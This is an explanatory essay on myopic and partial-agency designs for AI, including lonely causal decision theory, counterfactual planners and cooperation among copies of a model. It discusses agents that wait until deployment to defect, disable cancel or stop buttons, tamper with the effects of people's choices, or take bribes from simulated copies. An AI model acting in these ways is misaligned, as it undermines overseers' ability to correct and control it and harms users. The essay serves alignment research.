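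Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. Over 100 runs, each baseline reduced the change in users' tastes without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, because an accurate recommender kept showing users the same topics. Context swapping slowed learning at first, but eventually made the recommender more accurate and led to more drift.

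### Would a capable agent stay partial?

Demski had long assumed that "all agents want to be full agents". An agent that ignores a channel gives up whatever it could have gained through it, so a competitor that uses the channel should do better, and an agent that notices the loss has a reason to start using the channel. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Rohin Shah argued that a model able to reason could follow the same argument and should then move towards full agency, if it really was trying to maximise some simple function of the world's history. Shah also expected most restrictions of this kind to handicap powerful systems too much. Hubinger added that full agency may be simpler for a model to represent than agency with exceptions.

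Against this, Demski pointed out that partial agency is common in nature and that learning seems to produce it by default. A learner needs to try roughly the same thing many times and get feedback, so it has to divide its experience into episodes of some kind, and it tends to miss effects that carry over from one episode to another. Shah thought this happened because learning methods treat their examples as independent. Demski replied with the example of a learner that doesn't assume independence, but considers many hypotheses and gives each one more weight when its predictions succeed. If a hypothesis predicts badly now to make later data easier to predict, it loses weight relative to other hypotheses, which benefit from the easier data without having made the earlier errors. Evolution has a similar bias, since it favours a gene that helps its carriers relative to others even if the species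 as a whole reproduces less.

Demski concluded that designers should look for learning processes that favour partial agency, and should not expect to get it by adding carefully balanced incentives to a full optimiser. A selection process that neither rewards nor penalises a behaviour doesn't produce agents that are indifferent to it. Path-specific training therefore works better against steering that lowers the agent's reward than against steering that leaves the reward unchanged.

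The case for partial agency is about what training rewards, and Demski claimed only that it holds "if the rules of the game remain intact". Shah's worry is about an agent that already has its own goal and understands its situation. The experiments with simple learners bear on the case for partial agency but hardly at all on Shah's worry. An assistant given path-specific training might learn to care about satisfied users in general, including those who are satisfied because their expectations were lowered. If it later worked out that a remark about hotels would satisfy a user by lowering their expectations, the missing arrow in its training diagram would not stop it from making the remark.

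## What does lonely causal decision theory rule out?

*Lonely causal decision theory* (LCDT) removes arrows from the diagram an agent uses in its own reasoning, whereas path-specific training removes them only from the diagram that trainers use to score the agent. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed LCDT in 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where the utility nodes represent what the agent pursues, not a training reward.

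Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) was meant to produce an agent that never deceives its overseers. Deception seemed too hard to define and too easy for a capable system to hide, so the goal became a broader property that would exclude it along with some harmless behaviour. Limiting how far ahead the agent plans was unsatisfactory, because nobody knows where to set a limit that keeps the agent competent without leaving room for deception. LCDT sets no time limit and instead excludes plans that work by changing what another agent, or the same agent later, decides to do.

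### How the agent chooses

LCDT modifies causal decision theory (CDT), a standard account of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a CDT agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, and the probabilities in that calculation reflect what each option would cause. An LCDT agent does the same calculation after deliberately altering its causal model:

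1. The agent builds a causal model of its situation.
2. It marks every decision node, human or artificial, including its own later choices.
3. It follows each path from its present choice to another decision node and cuts the last link, which is the one that enters that node.
4. It fills the gap using a fixed *prior*, a set of probabilities for its own present choice, and works out how the other agent would behave on average under those probabilities.
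5. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility in the altered model.

In symbols, let π(a′) be the prior probability of option a′, and let P(d | a′) be the probability that another agent makes decision d after a′. The LCDT agent replaces P(d | a′) with the average

P̃(d) = Σ π(a′) P(d | a′), summed over all options a′,

and then chooses the option a with the highest value of

Σ P̃(d) U(a, d), summed over all decisions d.

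The chosen option still affects the utility U directly, but it no longer affects the probability of d. The agent can therefore predict what people will do, including how they will react to one another. It leaves out only how they would react to its own choice.

After the third step, no path from the present choice runs through anyone else's decision, so the agent sees nothing to gain by influencing what others decide.

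The agent makes these cuts only while choosing. It can learn from an accurate model in which people do respond to it, and Hubinger expected it to know that the cut links exist but not care about them. Path-specific objectives also cut arrows, but LCDT cuts the arrows into all other decisions, so designers don't have to choose a delicate part of the world.

### Five test problems

Shimi and Hubinger worked out by hand how an LCDT agent would behave in several small problems. In *imitation*, the agent and a human each choose one of two actions, and the agent scores 1 if the actions match. The human takes one action with probability 3/4. The agent's choice doesn't affect the human's, so there is no causal link between them for LCDT to cut, and the agent takes the action the human is more likely to take.

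*Iterated imitation* gives the agent a reason to fail on purpose. The agent scores points by matching the human's action in a series of rounds, and it knows what the human will do in every round except the last. If the agent gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the human will copy its latest action in the last round, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the human chooses at random. Suppose there are four early rounds worth 1 point each and a last round worth 20. Matching in the early rounds earns 4 + 10 = 14 points on average, while failing on purpose earns 20, so a CDT agent fails on purpose. An LCDT agent treats the human's last choice as fixed, so it counts only the points it would lose by failing and matches in every early round. The choice has the same structure as costly steering.

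An LCDT agent can fail the *approval* problem, in which it chooses between two actions and a human approves of only one. It picks the right action if a program compares its choice with the desired one. But if the human has to see the action and respond, the agent cuts the link from its action to the human in its causal model, so it is indifferent between the two actions even if it knows which one the human wants.

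In the *self-modification* problems, the agent can first change the algorithm it will use. A CDT agent gains nothing from this in simple imitation, but it can gain when its task is to imitate *HCH* (short for "humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary setup in which a person answers questions with help from simulated copies of that person, who can consult further copies. The agent contains a model of HCH, and it would make its task easy by altering that model to always give the same answer. An LCDT agent cuts every causal link leading out of its decision to modify itself, so it sees no benefit in the change. Shimi and Hubinger assume that it then does nothing, because that takes the least effort.

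The *(N,M)-deception problem* models an agent waiting for its overseers to stop watching. The agent passes through N training positions with an overseer and then M deployment positions without one, and it can't tell which position it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next position. Defecting in deployment earns 4 points. An agent that always cooperates gets 0.

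Shimi and Hubinger want the agent to always defect. If an agent with bad motives defects immediately, it reveals those motives during training, when people can still correct it.

With one position of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects

d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d².

The best policy the agent could fix in advance is therefore to defect with probability 5/8, which earns about 1.56 points on average, while always defecting earns 1. Shimi and Hubinger give the probability as 1/3. That figure appears to come from the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver can't tell two motorway exits apart and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both. If the driver exits with probability p, the expected score is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. Their conclusion still holds, because with either probability an agent following the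 best policy sometimes cooperates in training. If defecting in deployment also ends the game, adding deployment positions makes waiting more attractive. With one training position and ten deployment positions, the best probability of defecting falls to about 24%.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains why a driver who reasons causally wouldn't settle on always exiting. A driver who always exits can only be at the first exit. CDT treats the present choice as having no effect on the choice at the other exit, so the driver expects to do better by continuing once and then leaving at the second exit. Likewise, an agent that always defects must be in training, where cooperating just once appears to earn 4 points instead of 1.

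An LCDT agent cuts the causal link from its action to the overseer, so it expects the same result in training whatever it does. In deployment, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0, so the agent defects if there is any chance it is in deployment. This depends on the agent modelling the overseer as a decision node. If the overseer is an automatic check that the agent treats as ordinary machinery, the link stays and cooperating in training can be worthwhile again.

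### The York assistant

Shimi and Hubinger don't discuss an assistant that receives a series of instructions, but their rule applies easily to the York example. Suppose the assistant counts both instructions in full, an automatic grader awards the points, and the prior assigns equal probability to the plain and steering answers. The hotel request is then equally likely to be hard, worth 4 points, or easy, worth 10, so the assistant expects 7 points from it whatever it tells the user about trains.

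In the costly steering case, the plain answer is now worth 10 + 7 = 17 and the steering answer is worth 8 + 7 = 15, so the assistant doesn't steer. A different prior would change both totals by the same amount. The table adds the other cases and distinguishes two ways of handling a cancellation.

| Case | Plain | Influence | LCDT assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly steering | 17 | 15 | plain |
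| Free steering | 17 | 17 | either |
| Profitable steering | 17 | 18 | steers |
| Talking the user out of cancelling | 7 | 6.3 | leaves the user alone |
| Disabling the cancel button | 7 | 9 | disables it |

If the user awards the points, each rating is also a decision. Under the same prior, the assistant expects 9 points for the train recommendation in costly steering, halfway between 10 and 8, and so a total of 16 for either answer. It therefore has no reason to steer or to find a good train. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman made the same point about any LCDT agent whose reward comes from a person, since acting at random would look just as good to it. Holtman thought LCDT could work well when a sensor supplies the reward, because the agent would then do its job with less incentive to control the people around it.

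The assistant can't gain by changing what the user asks for, but it can still gain by changing how the user feels about the result, because a feeling is not a decision. Suppose a program scores the booking by how pleased the user sounds, and the remark about hotels makes the user pleased with any room, even one that doesn't match the request. The steering answer is then worth 8 + 10 = 18, against 17 for the plain one.

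LCDT also treats acting and advising differently. The late train scores 10 but arrives after the hotel's reception closes, which lowers the booking's score from 7 to 4. The early train scores 9 and leaves the booking at 7. If the assistant buys the ticket itself, no other decision comes between its choice and the arrival time. The early train is then worth 9 + 7 = 16 and the late one 10 + 4 = 14, so the assistant buys the early ticket. If it only recommends a train, the user decides whether to take it. The assistant then expects the same arrival time whichever train it recommends, so it recommends the late one.

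### Shaping an instruction and making it ineffective

An assistant can avoid an instruction by persuading the user not to give it, or by making sure the instruction has no effect once given. LCDT removes only the assistant's reason to persuade the user.

Suppose the assistant searches and books in one step, and the user then has a day to cancel. With a 30% chance of cancellation, booking normally is again worth 7. The assistant could also argue against cancelling, but this would annoy the user and lower the score for a completed booking to 9. An ordinary agent that expected the argument to work would value arguing at 9. The LCDT assistant still expects a 30% chance of cancellation, so it values arguing at 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

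Disabling the cancel button also lowers the score for a completed booking to 9, but it takes effect after the user's decision. The assistant still expects the user to press the button 30% of the time, but pressing it no longer cancels the booking. Disabling the button is worth 9, so the assistant does it. The non-refundable room works the same way.

The prior usually makes no difference to an LCDT agent's choices in the test problems. It can matter when the agent can influence something without going through another agent, and another agent also influences it. The cancel button meets both conditions. If the prior put the chance of cancellation at 5%, booking normally would be worth 9.5 and the assistant would leave the button alone.

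Joe Collman raised the general problem in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Suppose a person has to choose between buttons A and B, and the agent secretly swaps the buttons' wiring. This reverses what the choice does without influencing the choice itself. Collman argued that an agent could deceive someone to any extent by predicting their action and changing the action's consequences.

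Shimi admitted not having considered this, but thought it would count as open misbehaviour, not deception. The agent has no reason to hide the wiring, because it doesn't expect the discovery to change what anyone does. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the wiring, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. If trainers correct every case they notice, only the tampering they miss will remain.

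Hubinger confirmed that this kind of influence is allowed, writing that LCDT is "happy to influence nodes downstream of agent nodes" as long as the influence doesn't pass through the agents themselves. An assistant with access to a user's accounts would therefore have many options, such as filtering out a later message or saving a setting that overrides it.

### The burnt kite

Cutting links can leave the agent with a model that makes little sense. In another of Collman's examples, a person flying a kite may move it left, move it right or gesture angrily, each with probability 1/3. If the agent considers burning the kite, LCDT requires it to assume that these probabilities would stay the same, so it expects the person to keep steering a kite that no longer exists.

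Collman saw only two possibilities. Either the agent concludes that burning the kite does nothing, or it believes both that the kite is gone and that someone is probably flying it. The problem is widespread because almost any action with real consequences changes what other people can do later.

Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction. It appears only while the agent is choosing, so it doesn't corrupt what the agent learns, and Hubinger asked what harm it would do. Collman replied that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would expect its later self to produce the same output anyway. More generally, it might accept terrible side effects on people in exchange for a tiny gain. In York, an assistant might give the user's phone number to a ticket seller for a slightly better fare. If the seller then rang every evening, the assistant would treat the calls as unrelated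 to what it had done, because another agent had decided to make them.

Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one that already behaves well. If such an agent would delete itself in deployment, it will also do so in training, where people can see and correct it. Ideally, the agent defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Collman accepted this but doubted that developers could find an LCDT agent that behaved well in training, since most goals would lead it to ignore harm to people.

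Holtman took a milder view of the contradiction. A causal model always produces a score, even for a strange situation, and in this one the person would be miming with an invisible kite. The danger is that a strange model may lead the agent to act strangely. Collman also sketched a repair, in which the agent treats the set of actions open to other people as if it were part of their decisions. That removes the contradiction, but the agent would then expect an attempt to burn the kite to fail, and might conclude that its actions achieve almost nothing.

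### Plans that continue through the agent's later selves

An LCDT agent treats its own later decisions as fixed, but it can still carry out a long plan. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because its prior gives a high probability that its later self will finish the job. Its present work affects, through the half-built factory, how many paperclips get made, without having to change anyone's decision.

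Steven Byrnes asked what the prior should be. If the agent assumes it will do nothing after the present moment, it has no reason to begin a multi-step plan. But it also has no reason to think a problem through or gather background knowledge, which usually take several steps too. If it assumes it will keep choosing much as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi agreed with this description and added that no other agent could stand between the agent and the factory, but didn't know where the prior should come from.

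Even a prior that allows long plans doesn't make the agent gather information for its later self. A hotel search helps only because the assistant will use the results when it books, and LCDT cuts the link from the results to that later decision. When deciding whether to search, the assistant therefore expects the booking to be equally good either way. Putting a room in an online basket can still be worthwhile if the assistant expects to click "pay" later, because the basket changes what that click will do. With the right prior, an LCDT assistant may prepare physical or digital objects for its later self in this way.

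A commenter asked whether an agent clever enough to build a causal model would notice the missing links and restore them. Hubinger replied that the agent would have to decide to change how it makes decisions, and that LCDT prevents it from seeing any benefit in doing so. This defence assumes the agent already follows LCDT exactly. Another commenter doubted that it would, and imagined a capable agent noticing in its data that people did Y in 90% of the cases where agents like itself did X, and then relying on that pattern.

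### What counts as a decision

The protection also depends on the procedure's second step, marking the decision nodes. Shimi and Hubinger warn that if the agent models a human as a mechanism in which no single part is an agent, LCDT allows it to deceive that human. One commenter imagined an agent that would never try to influence a person but had found useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets". An assistant that predicted the user's next message from the statistics of past conversations, without marking that message as a decision, would calculate the original totals of 14 for the plain answer and 18 for steering, so it would steer.

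Shimi replied that marking is easier if agency is a natural concept for a capable system to learn. The hard part is getting the system to recognise that it has split an agent into parts, and to keep treating the whole agent as beyond its influence. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching it to copy the human habit of seeing agents almost everywhere, which would err on the side of caution.

An LCDT assistant expects its requests to make no difference to anything it treats as an agent. If it mistakes the hotel's booking system for an agent, it sees no point in booking a room. The same is true if a receptionist, whom it correctly treats as an agent, has to approve the booking. It also has no reason to ask whether the user minds changing trains, because it expects the same reply whether or not it asks. Shimi and Hubinger concede that their agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it".

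Holtman thought that imperfect marking could still suppress some manipulation. In a learned model, though, a single node may represent a part of the environment that includes both people and furniture, and someone would have to separate out the people before making the cuts.

### Versions with more links or fewer

Shimi and Hubinger also considered LCDT[N], in which the agent cuts a path only after it has passed through N other decisions. LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as N grows the agent behaves more like a CDT agent. They had hoped for a gradual tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but LCDT[1] already loses most of the safety. It fails on purpose in iterated imitation, doesn't always defect in the deception problem, and modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification except simple imitation. In the York example, the hotel request is the first decision after the train recommendation,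 so an LCDT[1] assistant would take into account how its recommendation affects that request and could gain by steering it.

Cutting more causal links didn't help either. In a symmetric version, the agent also assumes that other agents can't influence one another, so it can't predict HCH, which consists of people consulting each other. In another version, the agent assumes that everyone whose decisions it can't influence will choose whatever is worst for it. This makes it indifferent in some of the problems where LCDT does well, and Shimi and Hubinger doubted that such a paranoid agent would be productive.

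### Holtman's counterfactual planners

Holtman had already developed a general method that includes LCDT as a special case, described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). Holtman's *counterfactual planner* builds a model that deliberately differs from the real world, finds the best action in that model and then performs it in reality. An LCDT agent does this with a model in which nobody reacts to its present choice. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the cuts remove the agent's instrumental control incentive over other decisions.

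Holtman's planners alter different parts of the model. One plans with a model in which its emergency stop button doesn't work, although the button works in reality. The agent may predict that someone will press the button, but it plans as if it could carry on regardless. In the York example, booking normally is worth 10, because a cancellation has no effect in the planning model, and disabling the button is worth 9, so the assistant leaves the button alone. The LCDT assistant disables it, because LCDT fixes the user's decision but keeps its consequences.

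Another of Holtman's agents has an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. An ordinary planner that earns 10 points for making paperclips would rather enter a new function that gives it 10^10000 points. It would fight the people who guard the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of overpowering them. Holtman's agent plans as if its current reward function will apply forever, so it gains nothing by changing the terminal's input. It resembles an assistant that judges everything by its current instruction.

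That agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal but not to the terminal's metal, which it could use to make paperclips. It might therefore make later instructions ineffective, whatever their content. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper scrap nearby. Similarly, an assistant short of storage could delete the queue that holds the user's next message, unless its designers gave it an easier way to free up space.

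The stop button design leaves an indirect incentive to block the button, which LCDT would weaken. An agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips and block the button first, because threats work better on people who can't press it. Holtman advises overseers to watch for this. An LCDT agent expects that threats won't change anyone's decision, so it doesn't have this reason to block the button. Combining the two designs might cover more cases than either alone, although the combined agent would still see no benefit in asking for help.

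LCDT doesn't stop an agent from exploiting what it expects people to do. Holtman imagined a football robot that kicks better to the left. The goalkeeper expects a kick to the left, so the robot kicks right. Holtman first saw this as a form of deception that LCDT fails to prevent. Shimi pointed out that in a single kick the goalkeeper moves without seeing the robot's choice, so LCDT has no causal link between them to cut. Shimi added that a surprising kick hardly hides what the robot wants. Holtman accepted the correction about the link, and judged LCDT a useful but imperfect safety tool, about as useful as a time limit or steep discounting.

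### Imitating someone who can ask and advise

Shimi and Hubinger defend LCDT mainly by arguing that an LCDT agent can still imitate other agents. If its only aim is to do what HCH would do, the relevant causal path runs directly from its action to a comparison with HCH's answer. No other decision lies on that path, so the cuts don't affect the task. The agent also has no reason to tamper with HCH to make it easier to predict.

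Imitating a person recovers some of the usefulness that LCDT loses elsewhere. An assistant that imitates a good travel agent would ask whether the user minds changing trains because the travel agent would ask, even without expecting the question to have any effect. It would also dismiss hotel comparisons if the travel agent did, so whether it steers the user depends on whom it imitates.

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), Hubinger described LCDT as proof that a system can reason about distant consequences while caring only about which action it outputs. Yudkowsky objected that carefully choosing a plan's distant effects requires reasoning about them somewhere in the system. Another commenter, dxu, added that an accurate imitation of a deceptive process would itself deceive, while an inaccurate one would probably lose the abilities that made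 the process worth copying. Hubinger agreed that imitation can't make a deceptive process honest, and proposed imitating something honest that would be too slow or expensive to run directly. HCH was the obvious candidate, but Hubinger suspected that it wouldn't be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks.

Collman also argued that an efficient simulation of many people consulting each other would probably contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would ignore any effect its adjustments had through those parts, so it would be bad at improving the simulation. Hubinger called this "a real concern". The agent would try to simulate people without creating agents inside itself, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently. Holtman also worried that small errors in the model of one person could multiply as simulated people consulted others.

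Nobody appears to have built or trained an LCDT agent. Shimi and Hubinger suggested adding LCDT to a system that learns its own model of the world, or inspecting trained models for signs of it. An inspector looking for LCDT could overlook a model that was myopic in some other way. By November 2021 Hubinger doubted that a final solution would look much like LCDT, because specifying what counts as an agent makes the rule complicated. Training an LCDT agent would also require tasks on which LCDT and CDT agents choose differently. They make the same choice on simple imitation, so rewarding good imitation would not select for one over the other.

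## Can short-sighted agents at different times act as if they shared a long-term goal?

An agent that counts only its present reward may still make sacrifices for later steps if it believes that earlier instances of itself faced the same choice and made it in the same way. If it benefits from their sacrifices, it may conclude that agents who make the sacrifice do better than agents who don't. A short horizon doesn't rule out this reasoning, because it doesn't depend on any later reward.

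### The button game

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the problem with a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 points in the next one. Each episode contains one choice, and the agent considers only that episode's reward when choosing. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button because refraining, like deception during training, gives up reward now for more reward later. One reader found it odd that an action could change the reward in another episode. The reply was that linking the episodes is the point of the example, since it can reveal an agent that is not really myopic.

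Pressing adds a point whatever happened in the last episode. But if every agent presses, each one after the first scores 1 − 10 = −9, and if every agent refrains, each scores 0. An agent would therefore be 9 points better off under a deal in which it refrains if and only if its predecessor did.

The two agents can't negotiate, but they may not need to. *Superrationality*, an idea of Douglas Hofstadter's, holds that players who reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, and should therefore choose whatever is best if they all choose it. A superrational agent thinks that if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it refrains. (One sentence in the post has such agents "press the button", but the argument requires that they do not press it.)

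The agent treats its choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, and need not believe that the choice changes the past. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1 million if a predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already settled. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates each option by the results the person should expect on learning that they had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box.

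### A chain of steering answers

Steering that lowers an agent's own score can take the same form. Suppose a separate instance of the York assistant handles each instruction and counts only its own score. An instruction is easy only if the previous instance steered the user. A plain answer scores 10 on an easy instruction and 4 on a hard one, and steering lowers either score by 2.

| Present instance | Previous instance steered (easy) | Previous instance answered plainly (hard) |
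|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 10 | 4 |
| Steers | 8 | 2 |

An instance that reasons causally answers plainly, because that scores 2 points more in both columns. But if every instance answers plainly, each one after the first scores 4, and if every instance steers, each scores 8, so instances at different times are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

Let p be the probability that the previous instance chose as the present one does. An instance that uses its own choice as evidence expects

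steering: 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

plain: 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p

so it steers when p is greater than 2/3. The same calculation for the button gives a threshold of only 0.55, because the penalty is so much larger than the gain. The user would meet a series of assistants that each lower expectations for the next, although none of them cares how the next one scores.

A high rate of agreement between instances doesn't by itself justify steering. If each instance independently answers plainly 90% of the time, two instances agree 82% of the time. But the chance that the previous instance steered is 10% whatever the present one does, so the present one just loses 2 points by steering. Steering is worthwhile only if choosing it raises by more than a third the probability that the previous instance also steered. Some Q-learning agents kept cooperating because of a different kind of correlation,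 which came from their habits and involved no reasoning about copies.

The argument also weakens if instances know their place in the chain. The first instance has no predecessor, so it answers plainly. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on.

A more practical obstacle is that an assistant reads the request before answering it. If the user asks for any available room, the instance knows the request is easy and that it is choosing between 10 and 8, so even an EDT agent answers plainly. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* might still steer, because it picks the policy that would have looked best before it saw the request. Other agents would have a reason to steer only if the request didn't reveal its difficulty. This could happen if earlier steering had made the user a more generous grader, because that would change the score but not the wording of the request.

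### Not knowing which agent one is

Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect without any correlation between choices. In a second version of the game, pressing the button still earns 1 point, but it takes 10 points from every agent at a step after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know its own step might be one of those that lose points. If it assigns probability q to being past step 1,000, it expects to gain 1 − 10q points by pressing, so it refrains when q exceeds 10%. An agent at step 5 may protect later agents because, for all it knows, it is one of them. Philosophers call uncertainty about which observer one is *anthropic uncertainty*.

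Xu and Hubinger also give an example with two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before awarding points, a lone defector expects the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. This is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation, so each does better by cooperating. The effect resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy.

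An assistant usually knows which request it is handling, but it may not know whether it is in training or already released. If behaving well in training would lead to a large gain after release, it may behave well now, even though it gives up reward if it is in training, because it might instead be the released instance that receives the gain.

In a third game, the present agent can benefit an earlier one. A STOP button ends the game and gives the agent 1 point. A DEFERENCE button takes 1 point from it and gives the previous episode's agent 10. The agent may defer, even though STOP seems the better choice for an agent that already exists. Its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and would have no reason to create a successor that presses STOP. This is a *counterfactual mugging*, in which an agent accepts a loss because of what would have happened if it were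 the kind of agent that refuses. The predecessor may not need a simulation if it can predict its successor's choice by reasoning.

In York, an instance might follow its predecessor's note recommending a particular hotel chain, even if doing so loses it a point, because it thinks earlier instances pass work only to successors that follow their notes. Xu and Hubinger worry that a released model could defer to the values of its past versions in this way, especially if it loses little by deferring partially.

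### A deliberately dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger suggest that these agents are "too smart", and propose looking for a *dumb decision theory* (DDT). An agent that follows it should meet five conditions:

1. It always defects against copies of itself in prisoner's dilemmas, and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
2. It tries to cheat on *acausal trades*, deals between parties that can't communicate and rely on predicting each other. It can't bind itself in advance to keep such a deal.
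3. It never reasons about anthropic uncertainty, and always thinks it knows who it is.
4. It never gives in to counterfactual muggings.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these conditions, or creates one.

CDT meets the first, second and fourth conditions and may meet the third, but it fails the fifth. Suppose a predictor will examine a CDT agent tomorrow and then fill the boxes. If the agent changes its decision rule today so that it will take only the opaque box, the change causes the predictor to put $1 million in that box, so CDT recommends that the agent replace CDT with another rule. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in the change.

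A short horizon also removes this motive, unless the change would benefit the agent within that horizon, as it could for a per-instruction agent that spends hours on one task.

One commenter was uneasy about relying on AI systems that surpass people in many important ways but stay dumb in others. Someone replied that such an agent need not be stupid by its own standards, and might think that agents who trade acausally are giving up points for nothing. They conceded that the agent would earn less in the situations it is likely to meet, so competition could work against the design.

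### Rewarding simulated copies

A hostile party could exploit anthropic uncertainty. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a reader imagined a bad agent that simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards each copy for taking an action the bad agent wants. The real LCDT agent can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it may take that action to collect the reward.

LCDT doesn't prevent this, because the reward can come from a simple program that checks what the copy did. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT leaves the link to it in place. The reader added that the method could also undermine how LCDT is supposed to address deception, by making an agent with bad motives reveal them during training.

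In costly steering, suppose the real assistant loses 2 points by steering and each simulated copy gains a bonus of b. If the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, steering pays when

1,000b > 2,

so a bonus of just over 0.002 points is enough. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is a copy, the bonus has to exceed 198 points. Limiting how many points the assistant can care about would therefore help. With a maximum bonus of 10, the bribe works only if the assistant thinks the chance that it is a copy is greater than 1/6.

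The reader suggested giving the agent better beliefs or a different decision theory. An agent that considered only the most likely picture of the world wouldn't act on a small chance that it is in a simulation. But a commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post pointed out that this wouldn't help if the agent thought a simulation was the most likely explanation. The same commenter thought the third DDT condition was too weak, since an agent can be sure who it is and also sure that it is in a simulation. The agent would need the much more specific belief that humans created it and that no other intelligence had arranged those humans. The commenter doubted that developers could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

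Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a related speculation that a myopic AI might believe a future AI is simulating it and will reward it for helping with a takeover. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, warns that outsiders might influence such systems through "remote incentives", without access to the developers' project, partly because the AIs would be satisfied with so little.

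### Do language models cooperate with copies?

Instances of one language model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they are more alike than any two people. Recent experiments suggest that many models reason from this similarity when someone points it out. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player earned nothing. The researchers told each model in the prompt to maximise its own points and gave a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own.

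When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They completed the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even against a player described as 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

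The models' written reasoning often contained the same kind of calculation as the York chain. Most often, a model treated the percentage as the chance that the other player would copy its choice, and assumed that a player who didn't copy would defect. Cooperating is then the better choice when the percentage is above 50%. In a few cases, the model assumed that a player who didn't copy would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. The first assumption would make steering more attractive in York, because the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if a previous instance that doesn't copy always answers plainly.

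This cooperation seems to have been largely selfish. A judge model found that the players' reasoning regularly referred to their own payoff and seldom to the total for both players. It also found that superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose. This matters for myopia because an agent can reason this way without caring about any other instance.

The models were also easy to convince that they were similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when the prompt said the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to read others' answers and reasoning and then compare themselves with them, the models reported high similarity even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. A model that overestimates p could steer in cases where it wouldn't if its estimate were accurate.

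The prompt's wording also had a large effect. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma 4 cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. Most of the models tested cooperated much less in a game with three players. The York chain avoids this three-player problem because each instance depends only on the one before it.

### Would instances of one model coordinate in practice?

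A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that the usual reinforcement learning methods push reward-seeking models to defect against their copies in prisoner's dilemmas, because these methods reinforce each action according to the reward it earned given what the copies did.

Researchers demonstrated this by having Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, scoring 16 answers to each prompt against one another. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. When half of the 16 answers cooperate, a defector averages about 1.07 points and a cooperator about −0.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each player would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

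After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about problems of this kind, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The training closely matched the dilemma it was meant to affect, so more varied training would probably have a weaker effect. Training at γ = 0, which discourages steering that sacrifices immediate reward, should work in the same direction in York.

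More reasoning can also make models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse than traditional language models at sustaining cooperation in public goods games, in which each player gains by letting the others contribute. Kundu and colleagues' prompt also told the models how similar the players were, whereas an assistant in ordinary use would have to notice the chain for itself. Instances that share weights also see different conversations. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

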